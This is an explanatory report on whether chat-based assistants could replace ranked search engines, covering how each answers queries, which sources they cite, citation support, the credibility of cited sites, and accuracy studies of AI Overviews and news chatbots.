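# Whether chat-based assistants could replace conventional search engines: evidence on answers, citations and user behaviour

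## How a ranked search engine and a chat-based assistant answer a question

A ranked search engine, the kind Google ran for most of its history, takes a few words or a question and returns an ordered list of links to web pages, with a short extract under each. The person then opens the pages and reads them. A chat-based assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes an answer using a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. The assistant usually searches the web before it writes, puts links beside its sentences and takes follow-up questions. Google now offers both kinds of result on one site.

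How far one could take the place of the other depends on which parts of the job each does, and a question with several conditions shows this better than a simple one. Take a household choosing between two family cars, a hybrid and a petrol model, that wants to know which costs less to run at 12,000 miles a year. Probably no page on the web contains the answer for those two cars at that mileage. Somebody, or something, has to assemble it:

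yearly cost = (miles ÷ miles per gallon) × price of a gallon + insurance + tax + servicing

With invented figures of 60 and 40 miles per gallon and fuel at £6 a gallon, the hybrid burns 200 gallons (£1,200) and the petrol car 300 (£1,800). The hybrid is £600 ahead on fuel. It loses that lead if it costs over £600 a year more to insure, tax and service.

### What the ranked engine does, and what it leaves to the user

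Google describes its search engine in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving results. Because there is no central register of web pages, a program called Googlebot finds new pages by following links from known ones and reading lists that site owners submit. It opens each page in a recent version of the Chrome browser and runs the page's scripts, because many sites load their text that way. Site owners can block Googlebot, and it cannot log in to sites. It also will not find things like an insurance quote, which an insurer calculates for one driver after they fill in a long form.

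Indexing organises the fetched pages so that a computer can search them quickly. Google analyses the text, titles and images, groups pages with near-identical content, picks one to represent each group and stores the result. The classic structure is the inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the pages that contain each word, and it also records how often and where the word appears on each page. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google, 2021) explains that such an index treats words as tokens and stores nothing about their meaning. Engines therefore add synonyms to the query, and many now keep a second index of vectors, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together.

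When the household types its question, the search engine pulls a set of candidate pages from its index, scores each one and sorts them by score. Google's scoring uses hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device. Google sells advertisements separately and does not accept payment for a higher ranking. The scoring often uses neural networks, so conventional search has used machine learning for years.

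Ranked engines have also long answered some questions outright. Google shows boxes of facts from its Knowledge Graph, a database about people, places and things, and converts currencies on request. Metzler and colleagues point out that this only works for facts the database holds. A comparison of running costs is not one of them, so the household gets a page of links to the makers' specifications, a magazine review, a cost calculator and a few owners' forum threads. The household has to choose which to open, notice that a maker's laboratory fuel figure differs from an owner's real one, find the missing numbers, and do the sum.

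### What the assistant takes over

The assistant does most of that work itself. Google describes the steps in its documentation for developers who connect its language model, Gemini, to Google Search. The model determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more search queries, reads the results and writes a reply with citations. Researchers use the term retrieval-augmented generation for this design, in which a program fetches documents and the language model writes its answer from them.

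The assistant rarely searches using the person's exact words. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then run a narrower search, such as the name of one drug candidate plus the word "conference". It can also use saved details about the user in its queries. If someone who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants in that city.

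Google calls sending several related queries at once "query fan-out". Its guide for website owners gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. The car question would plausibly break into searches for each model's fuel economy, the current price of petrol, the tax due and typical insurance costs. With an assistant, the user can state the conditions in the question itself. *The future of search*, from the University of Washington Information School, makes the same contrast: a person can search for the best nonstick skillet and click through the results, or ask an assistant for the best one under $40.

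A chat-based assistant adds citations when it writes its answer. Google's developer documentation shows an example reply to the question of who won the 2024 European football championship. One sentence gives the score of the final and links to Al Jazeera, and the other counts Spain's titles and links to UEFA, the governing body of European football. The software attaches each link by recording the positions of the first and last characters it covers, and the user sees a small clickable mark. A link does not guarantee that the page supports the sentence. OpenAI warns users that citations can be wrong or out of date and tells them to open the source and check.

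What the model learned in training can affect an answer at several points, starting with whether it searches at all. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, writes that Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. Petrol prices clearly qualify. The fuel economy of a car that has been on sale for six years may not, in which case the figure comes from training and has no source page. Training also influences which costs the model looks up. If it never searches for the hybrid's loss of resale value, the answer omits that cost and the reader sees no sign of the omission. The model can also use its training to fill gaps in what it finds. If the pages give servicing costs for only one car, a careful assistant would point out the gap, but a careless one would supply a typical figure for the other car, and the reader's only sign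 of this would be a sentence with no link.

### The index underneath

All of this still depends on crawling, indexing and ranking. Google builds its written answers from its ordinary Search index, and a page can appear in them only if it is in that index and can be shown in Search with an extract. OpenAI sends ChatGPT's rewritten queries to outside search providers, and its *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as one of them for business and university customers. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, also uses Bing, as the trade publication InfoQ (2025) reported. OpenAI also runs a crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and ranks results by several factors of its own.

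An assistant therefore has many of the same limits as the search engine it uses. If the insurer's quote appears only after someone fills in a form, neither system will find it through the index. Browser agents, programs that operate a website on a person's behalf, could in principle fill in the form, though this is a different mechanism from search. Google's guide already advises site owners to prepare for such agents.

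### Three kinds of product

People meet written answers in three settings, and studies of one do not automatically carry over to another.

An AI Overview is a summary that Google places above the ordinary results for some queries. Google decides query by query whether to show one, without the user asking for it. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* states that the feature cannot be switched off, though selecting the "Web" filter after a search leaves only text links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries from a single location in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026 and found an overview on 13.7% of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Trending queries lean towards the news, so the overall rate may be different for everyday searches.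 Still, a household comparing two cars will probably get a summary if it types a full question, but may well not if it types only the car names and "running costs".

AI Mode is Google's separate conversational page, where a written answer replaces the list of results. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) introduced it as an opt-in trial for people who wanted written answers to more of their searches. It uses earlier questions as context, so if a user asks it to compare cats and dogs and then asks which lives longer, the second answer is still about cats and dogs. It can show plain links instead when Google's systems have too little confidence in a written answer.

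People visit standalone assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini's own site and app) deliberately. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) treats this as the main distinction for measurement. Researchers can observe what a person does before and after visiting an assistant, whereas an AI Overview is part of the search it appears in.

| | Where the person meets it | Who decides on a written answer | What becomes of the list of links |
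|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overview | Top of Google's ordinary results page | Google, for each query | It stays, below the summary |
| AI Mode | A separate Google page | The person, though Google may return links only | The answer takes its place and carries links |
| Standalone assistant | Its own site or app | The person | There is none, only cited sources |

These products change quickly. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (2026), Hema Budaraju, a Google vice president, announced another set of changes to how links appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a study of either describes the version available when it was conducted.

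### The 2021 proposal and the 2022 objection

The argument over whether search should work this way predates the products. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler and colleagues argued that a ranked engine responds to a question with documents to read, when people would rather consult an expert. They saw the need for ranking as a symptom of this problem, since the engine returns a set of possible answers and the user has to choose. Language models in 2021 could already write a direct answer, but they made things up and could not point to the documents behind a statement, which is why the paper's subtitle calls them dilettantes. OpenAI made much the same complaint about ranked engines in its 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*.

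The four researchers proposed getting rid of the index. Engineers would train one "corpus model" on the documents and an identifier for each, so that the model learned which words belong with which documents as well as which words tend to follow one another. The model could respond to a query with a list of identifiers, as in ordinary search, or to a question with a written answer and references. Training would replace indexing, and running the model would replace retrieval and ranking. Their example was a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns relevant pages with extracts, and a plain language model returns a fluent paragraph of unknown origin. Their system would return a paragraph with its sources, as a good Wikipedia article does.

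The paper acknowledges obstacles to this approach. The web can grow without limit, so the number of identifiers would keep increasing, and nobody knew how to add new pages to such a model without further training. The paper carries a disclaimer that it is a research proposal, not a roadmap for any Google product.

In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) objected to replacing search engines with chat-based assistants. They argued that a language model learns only which words go together and has no access to their meaning, so its text is not a trustworthy source, however fluent. They also argued that nothing in the design ensures that the text is reliably tied to the page it cites. Their larger objection concerned the reasons people search. They conceded that a dialogue system could help people look up a fact, but argued that a single composed answer is a poor tool for finding out what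 exists or working out what to ask.

One of their examples is a tenant who asks for help avoiding eviction. Results on the web include government offices, charities with and without religious ties, and predatory firms. A list lets the tenant see that range and start sorting it, while a written answer blends some of it into a paragraph. Another example is someone buying a mattress, who may not yet know what one should cost or which features matter, and learns this by browsing. The advice nurse example came from a friend of Bender's. In the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender said the friend waited on hold for a nurse who then could not help, because the friend had the wrong medical plan. Bender said a person would have asked about the plan first, and a page of links would have shown the different plans.

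The technical half of this objection is now much weaker. It applied to a model with no index, but later products kept the index and link to pages that a search has just returned. Models also reason far better than they did in 2022, when Shah and Bender could write that a dialogue agent would need advances out of science fiction to stand in for a human information specialist. Today's assistants can deal with the nurse problem by asking, "which insurer are you with?"

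People who ask an assistant may never see information that would have changed their question. A household browsing car reviews may discover that loss of resale value outweighs fuel costs, whereas an assistant may mention this or may answer only what was asked. Orchard and Lodoen (2026), in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*, raise a broader concern that people learn to judge sources by gathering and sifting them, and that chatbots shorten or remove this practice. Google acknowledges in its account of AI Mode that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may draw different responses, and a person who asks only one of these would not know. Neither *Situating Search* nor Orchard and Lodoen's paper reports an experiment, so neither measures how much people lose by skipping the list of results or whether they would have used it well.

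### What "replace" can mean

Much of the disagreement about assistants and search engines comes from three different claims that share one verb.

The written answer may replace the list of links. It has done so in AI Mode and in every standalone assistant, and partly in AI Overviews, where the list still appears below the answer. Shah and Bender's point about comparing sources concerns this change, whoever runs the service.

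The 2021 proposal was that a language model could replace the index, but none of the products described here works that way when it searches. An assistant that answers purely from memory comes closest, though its makers have it search when the information is recent or likely to change.

Replacement could also mean that people stop using search engines, a change in habits that could happen whether or not the technology changes. Someone who switches entirely to ChatGPT no longer uses Google's results page, but may still be sending queries to Bing without knowing it. Someone who reads an AI Overview and closes the tab is still using Google without following its links. Iannelli and Ai cite a large study that followed the same users before and after they started using assistants and found no drop in their use of search.

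### A true answer and a supported one

Comparing the two systems also requires testing written answers separately for accuracy and citation support. An answer is accurate if it is true, judged against a known correct answer or an expert's marking scheme. Its citations support it if the linked pages contain what the answer attributes to them. An accurate answer can cite pages that don't support it, and an inaccurate answer can correctly report what a mistaken page says.

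Suppose the assistant writes that the hybrid does 60 miles per gallon and links to a review. If the review gives 60 and the car does 60, the sentence is true and the citation supports it. If the review gives 60 for an older version and the current one does 52, the citation fully supports the sentence, but the sentence is false. If 60 is right but the link leads to a page about the car's boot space, the sentence is true but unsupported, and the household can't tell it from a lucky guess. No page contains the conclusion that the hybrid is £600 a year cheaper on fuel, because the model calculated it. A checker has to decide whether links to the fuel figures and the petrol price are enough to support the calculation.

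The second test hardly applies to a ranked engine, because its extracts come from the pages themselves and it makes few statements of its own. Metzler and colleagues warned in 2021 that if one process writes an answer and another adds the references afterwards, the references may not match the text.

Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. These rates had little to do with how credible the cited sites were, so citing better sources does not necessarily prevent such mismatches.

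## Which web pages each system draws on

Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini assistant all search Google's index, so one might expect them to arrive at much the same pages. Mostly they don't. Researchers usually measure source overlap with Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = pages in both lists ÷ different pages in the two lists together

Suppose the household comparing a hybrid with a petrol car gets five ordinary results: the maker's specifications, a magazine review, a cost calculator, a forum thread and an insurer's guide. The AI Overview above them also cites five pages: the same review, the same calculator, a YouTube video, a government fuel-economy page and a newspaper article. Two pages appear in both lists, and the lists contain eight different pages in all, so the similarity is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Two of the five pages on each list also appear on the other,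 so the overlap is greater than 0.25 might suggest.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini on 7 and 8 December 2025. About 5,000 were representative searches by real users, and the rest included shopping queries, debate questions, requests for explanations and "near me" searches. For the 7,439 queries on which all three systems returned sources, average similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and the first page of ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and the ordinary results, and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews. Each system returned about nine pages per query, so a similarity of 0.18 means fewer than three pages in common. Similarity was lowest for product searches, at 0.08 between the ordinary results and either of the other two.

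Two conventional search engines can also return very different pages, so low overlap does not show that the language model is responsible. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's for 100 of the queries, using rank-biased overlap. This score also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. Google and Bing scored 0.14. On the full set of queries, Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 against AI Overviews and 0.21 against Gemini. A person who moves from Google to Bing therefore changes sources at least as much as one who starts reading the overviews.

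### The same search twice

The ranked engine is clearly more consistent in the sources it returns. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same city and type of device. They then made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or "United States" to "U.S.", or adding a question mark. The table gives the rank-biased overlap between the two source lists, where 1 means identical.

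| System | Same query, run twice | Query slightly reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Gemini's sources vary so much when the same query is repeated that rewording the query adds little further variation. AI Overviews are the most sensitive to phrasing, and when their sources changed, the summary text tended to change too.

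The difference in stability between ordinary search results and AI sources grows over longer gaps. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five systems that write answers, and repeated the queries about two months apart. The two sets of ordinary results had a Jaccard similarity of 45%, compared with 18% for the two sets of AI Overview sources. The ordinary results provide a baseline because the web itself changes in two months. The range of topics in the answers stayed largely the same.

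Conclusions were less stable than topics. The same researchers asked each system questions with a yes, no or mixed answer, then repeated them after five minutes and after a day. Depending on the system and its settings, between 9% and 27% of verdicts changed within five minutes. For example, an AI Overview on whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre began with "No", and another five minutes later began with "Yes".

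### Memory or the web

An assistant can also answer without using any web pages. Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries, covering politics, science, shopping, general questions and current trends, and counted the links each system returned. AI Overviews returned a median of nine links. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that searched the web only when it judged a search useful returned a median of zero, and a version that always searched returned four. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these counts are weak evidence about today's ChatGPT.

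The optional-search version could answer questions about settled facts from memory. When asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, it made no searches and got every one right. Sonar, Perplexity's model, fetched almost nine pages per question and also got every one right. AI Overviews cited about six pages per question and made the only mistake in the test, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country Georgia. The optional-search version did worse on recent events. When the researchers entered the trending query "ricky hatton cause of death", about the British boxer, it wrongly answered that Hatton was alive.

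To compare topic coverage, the team had a language model list the concepts that appeared across all the outputs for a query, then calculated the share of them in each output. Ordinary search results covered 78% on average, judging only by their titles and extracts, while the five answer-writing systems ranged from 71% to 78%. The first five ordinary results usually reached high coverage, so the wider reading that AI systems do in the background did not add noticeably more topics.

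The systems covered similar numbers of concepts on average, but each answer-writing system shared only 60% to 68% of its concepts with the ordinary results for the same query. Ordinary results did better on vague or broken queries such as "when did Queen Elizabeth". In the 10% of queries where the systems agreed least, ordinary results covered a median of 67% of the concepts and AI Overviews 55%. A list of results can cover several possible meanings of a query, whereas a written answer tends to settle on one. Coverage measures only whether a topic appears, so a false statement about a topic scores as well as a true one.

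### Google's "top web results"

Google describes AI Overviews as showing information "backed up by top web results". Xu and colleagues tested this claim in an audit. Each day they searched Google for the queries then trending on Google Trends in 19 subject categories, using a new browser profile with no history or cookies so that earlier searches could not influence the results. They saved every overview, the pages it cited and all the other links on the first page of results. In total they collected 7,583 overviews with 61,212 citations, a median of eight per overview.

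On average, 29.8% of the sites that an AI Overview cited did not appear on Google's first page for the same query, while 31.5% were among the first five results and 48.0% among the first ten. Kirsten and colleagues had found similar results with different queries half a year earlier. In their study, 47% of the sites in AI Overviews were in Google's top ten, and 27% were not in the top 100.

Whether this contradicts Google's description depends on what counts as a top result. With query fan-out, a page that ranks third for one of the related searches may not rank at all for the words the person typed. That would fit both Google's description and the measurements, but neither team could observe the related searches. A reader who skips the summary and scrolls down the results will miss about three in ten of the sites the summary used.

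The cited sites missing from the page scored slightly higher for credibility than those that appeared on it, and far fewer were social media or video platforms.

### Are the sources better or worse?

Two research teams have reached opposite conclusions about whether Google's AI Overviews cite more credible sites than its ordinary results. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 11,372 English-language queries through Google from up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. They rated sites using Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that covers news outlets and other publishers. AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sites than the ordinary results did, and significantly more low-credibility ones. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings by experts and members of the public. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York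 Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Sites in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for the other links on the page.

This result could come from the measure alone. Aral and colleagues sorted sites into two classes, merging the database's medium tier into the low one. That sorting ignores how far a site's score is from the dividing line, which an average takes into account. For example, an overview might cite two sites scoring 0.95 and two scoring 0.55, next to four ordinary results that all score 0.65. If the line between high and low is 0.60, half the overview's sites are low and none of the ordinary results are, yet the overview has the higher average score, 0.75 to 0.65.

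Xu and colleagues checked whether the choice of ratings explained their result. When they repeated the comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's own factual-reporting scores, the overviews still scored higher. A third set of ratings, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference. The check did not reproduce the two merged classes exactly, but it makes the ratings a less likely explanation than the queries and the definition of the first page.

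Aral and colleagues drew most of their queries from older research collections of general questions. Xu and colleagues used whatever was trending, and just over half of their queries were about sport. A trending query about a match brings up a long page full of social posts and clips. The pages in this audit carried about 32 links each, and half of those went to platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. Only 14% of the overviews' citations did. An overview has little trouble beating that page on average, and the advantage disappears when the comparison covers only the links people are most likely to read:

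| Ordinary links counted | Mean score, AI Overview sites | Mean score, ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The overview column shifts a little because each row includes only queries with rated sites on both sides.)

The overview's sources are therefore no more credible than the top result, and may be slightly less so, but they are more credible than results far down the page. Grossman and colleagues provide a third comparison, using queries about members of the US Congress and the runners-up in their races. Media Bias/Fact Check rated 10.6% of the ordinary results, 11.4% of the sites in AI Overviews and 15.0% of those in Gemini's answers as medium or low in credibility. At most 0.6% of the sites in any of the three were in the lowest tier,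 so most of those in the combined group were rated medium.

All of these figures rely on incomplete ratings, which covered about a fifth of the sites in Aral and colleagues' data. In the larger audit, they covered 60% of the overviews' citations and 49% of the other links. An unrated manufacturer's page may be the best source for a car's fuel economy. The ratings also apply to whole sites, and a good newspaper can publish a poor article.

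The teams also disagree about whether AI answers favour big sites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited sites, and less often to small sites, than ordinary results did. Grossman and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 37.8% of ordinary results coming from the top 1,000 sites, against 36.5% for AI Overviews. Gemini's share was much lower, at 27.9%. The two teams used different popularity rankings, and a gap of 1.3 percentage points could easily reverse with a different ranking or set of queries.

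### Claims that attract misinformation

Average credibility matters less to someone checking whether a rumour is true. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested ChatGPT (running GPT-4o and then GPT-5), Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Qwen Chat with web search switched on. They used 100 claims that fact-checking organisations had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They worded each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker would and three as someone who believed it would.

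Among sites with a credibility rating, most citations went to credible ones: 86% for Perplexity, 80% for Qwen Chat, 75% for GPT-4o and 71% for GPT-5. Sites of low credibility made up 0.7%, 1.1%, 2.3% and 2.0% respectively, and most of the rest were rated in between. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. Perplexity cited about six, and 3.5% of its conversations included one. GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine. Across the assistants, the researchers counted about 130 citations of disinformation sites on that topic and tied roughly three-quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets.

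When questions were worded as if the user believed the claim, the share of low-credibility sites among GPT-4o's sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%. The margins of error overlap, and the other assistants' sources barely changed. The difference was much larger with GPT-5's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. With this mode on, 86% of its citations were credible, against 70% without it. ChatGPT chose when to use the mode and did so in only 58 of 600 conversations, so the questions may have differed as well as the reasoning. Vykopal and colleagues did not run the claims through a conventional search engine, so their figures cannot show whether one would have done better.

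### When publishers refuse

The best source for a question may be unavailable to an assistant because the site's owner has refused permission. A website's robots.txt file lists which pages crawlers may fetch, and reputable crawlers follow it. Google lets sites use this file to keep their content out of Gemini's training and the sources Gemini consults, by blocking the name Google-Extended. The block does not affect a site's ranking in ordinary search or, according to Google, its use in AI Overviews.

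Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including the *New York Times*, Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited, although Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews had each used them for at least 20 queries. All of them blocked Google-Extended. Sites that blocked it were also less likely to appear in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, even after the researchers allowed for popularity and subject. The block should not have had that effect, so the sites that choose to block may differ in some other way that makes AI Overviews less likely to use them.

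Chatbots can differ widely in how often they cite the same news source. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search over 14 days in February 2026. They wrote the questions from same-day BBC stories in six languages, so a BBC article contained the answer to each one. xAI's Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 0.2%, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o mini in 0.0%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it. The other two chatbots were Gemini models, whose sources are harder to trace because they return redirect links instead of page addresses.

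Suzgun and colleagues doubt that Grok cites the BBC more than other chatbots do simply because it is better at finding pages. The BBC enforces its robots.txt restrictions and has threatened Perplexity with legal action over copying its content, so a company that respects the restrictions will cite the BBC less. Suzgun and colleagues point to a report by the security firm DataDome that one request for Grok to fetch a page set off 16 requests from 12 internet addresses, none of which identified itself as Grok. The chatbots that did not cite the BBC still picked the right answer to most of the questions by using other outlets. Their users get the facts without a citation to the newsroom that reported them, and the answers do not mention the omission.

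The language of a question narrows the range of sources further. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, including every Hindi news outlet. Sources also differed between chatbots. Claude cited no *Guardian* articles in four of the six regions, and GPT-4o mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera for Arabic questions. People who choose an assistant are therefore also partly choosing which newspapers their answers draw on, without seeing a list of them.

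### Comparing views

Readers of a list of results can usually see where sources disagree. Kirsten and colleagues labelled each of the top ten ordinary results for their yes-or-no questions, and all ten agreed in only 16% of cases. The answer-writing systems reduced the same kind of material to one verdict, which was a plain yes or no 74% of the time. Grossman and colleagues found a similar pattern with debate questions, such as whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. A third of the AI Overviews opened by agreeing or disagreeing. Gemini did so in only 5.6% of its answers, so this is a design choice that a company can change.

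Aral and colleagues measured variety directly by converting each sentence or bullet point of an overview, and each extract in the ordinary results, into a vector representing its meaning, then calculating how far apart the items were on average. Overviews were less varied in every subject category, even after software had paraphrased both sets of text to even out the writing style. Some of that gap is inevitable, because sentences in one answer are meant to fit together, unlike extracts from separate pages. The gap is compatible with the equal topic coverage that Kirsten and colleagues found, because an answer can mention every topic and still describe them all from one point of view.

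When an assistant draws on a narrow range of sources, a person comparing views does not see the other positions, though asking for the best sources against the answer may bring some of them back. The sources can also vary from one request to the next, so two people who type the same question can get different ones, and sometimes different verdicts, with no sign that this has happened. Asking twice is a quick test of how settled an answer is, but a poor way to find a source again, so it helps to save the address of any page that may need to be shown to somebody else later.

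## How often the answers are correct

Testers need to know the right answer to mark a response, so most published accuracy figures come from short questions about dates, names and numbers. The figures are a much weaker guide to questions with no agreed answer, such as which car a household should buy, than to factual ones, such as a car's official fuel economy.

### The New York Times test of AI Overviews

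The best-known figure for Google's summaries, about nine correct answers in ten, comes from Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building custom AI models. The *New York Times* asked Oumi to test AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled for testing language models. The newspaper's article, also published in the *Miami Herald* as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes two rounds of 4,326 searches. In October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, 85% of the overviews were correct. In February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3, 91% were correct, but the pages they linked to were less likely than in October to support them fully.

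Oumi used a program that ran a Google search for each question, expanded the overview and took a screenshot, from which a text-recognition model extracted the text. If no overview appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, several times, so the results measure how often an overview is right once Google shows one. Because part of the study checked citations, Oumi also dropped any question whose overview cited something other than specific passages that the program could find. The 91% is a share of the overviews that remained.

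A judge model then compared each overview with the known answer and marked it right or wrong. Oumi's write-up names this judge as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. Several readers objected that one AI cannot reliably mark another. Oumi replied that people had checked a small sample of the marks by hand, and that it had used the error rates they found to adjust its estimates. A simple version of such an adjustment is:

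measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − a) + (1 − true accuracy) × b

Here a is the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly fails, and b is the share of wrong answers that it wrongly passes. With invented values of 2% for a and 10% for b, a measured accuracy of 91% means a true accuracy of 92%. The judge's errors can be corrected for if both rates are known, but b is hard to estimate from a small sample. If nine answers in a hundred are wrong, checking a hundred marks by hand gives only about nine cases from which to estimate it.

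The judge assessed only the answer to the question asked. If the question was when a museum opened, an overview that gave the right year but the wrong name for its founder would count as correct.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. That limits how much SimpleQA's wrong answers can affect the results, though three points would still be a third of the 9% error rate.

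Oumi's reply does not address the complaint about what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and that it was meant for models without web access. The questions are therefore unusually hard to answer from memory, but many become easier once a search finds the right page. Google's testing found that Gemini 3 working alone gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company says overviews do better because they draw on search results. The 91% could therefore be higher or lower than the accuracy on ordinary searches.

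### What a 9% error rate means for one person

If every question were as hard as those in SimpleQA, someone who asks ten questions a day and reads an overview for each would get 0.9 wrong answers a day on average, or 27 in a 30-day month. The chance of a day with no errors would be 0.91^10, or about 0.39, so about six days in ten would include at least one wrong answer.

Real questions vary more in difficulty. If eight of the ten were easy, with a hypothetical error rate of 1%, and two were as hard as SimpleQA, the average would fall to 0.26 wrong answers a day, or about one every four days. The person would still be unable to tell which answer was wrong, because Google prints the same warning to double-check under every overview.

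The *Times* article also estimates that the overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles a year. Five trillion a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. Xu and colleagues found one on 13.7% of trending queries, which would cut the total to about 7 million an hour. That figure still applies SimpleQA's error rate to every kind of search, including searches for a bank's login page.

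The true error rate could also be higher than 9%. An overview of a disputed or fast-changing subject makes many statements, any of which could be wrong, and SimpleQA does not cover such subjects. Outsiders cannot calculate the hourly total of errors because that requires a random sample of real searches and the overviews they produced, which only Google has.

### Same-day news

News is a harder test of an assistant's search because the events happened after the model's training ended. In the February 2026 audit that traced BBC citations, Suzgun and colleagues also graded the six chatbots' answers to the 2,100 questions, 12,600 answers in all. They wrote 25 questions a day for each of six regional BBC services. Each question asked for a detail from one article, such as a figure or a place, and offered five options, with plausible near misses as the wrong ones.

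Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 means little. When an earlier test based on weekly news quizzes appeared in 2022, the best systems scored about 60% on it.

People don't normally give a chatbot five options to choose from, so the researchers reran one day's questions, from 6 April 2026, without the options and had three judge models mark the replies. Accuracy across the six chatbots fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on the judge. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and GPT-4o mini 22, but the ranking stayed the same. The overall drop of 16 to 17 points suggests that the options had helped the chatbots answer correctly. Another sign of this is that, with web search switched off,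 the chatbots still picked the right option for 51% to 61% of the US and Canada questions, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

All six chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five regions. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary by two of the researchers for Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, puts the error rate excluding GPT-4o mini at about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, and their errors came from the sources they retrieved. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10% after retrieving an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%.

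In this audit, "accurate" means agreeing with the BBC story, so some of the errors are really disagreements between sources. The answer of 10% to the sailors question contradicted the BBC's article, but the researchers accept that such answers can be defensible as general knowledge. They found a similar problem in a question about the length of the India–Bangladesh border. The article said 2,500 miles, while the usual official figure is 4,096 kilometres. Two other things may have widened the Hindi gap. The BBC's Hindi service publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled badly in every language, and all the queries came from servers in the United States.

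### Why the answers went wrong

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and took the majority view. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic but with different details, as with the sailors, and reported it accurately. Search problems therefore account for 71.5% of the errors. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct page. In a further 9.2%, the chatbot had the right information but the scoring program could not read its formatting, which a human reader might not have minded.

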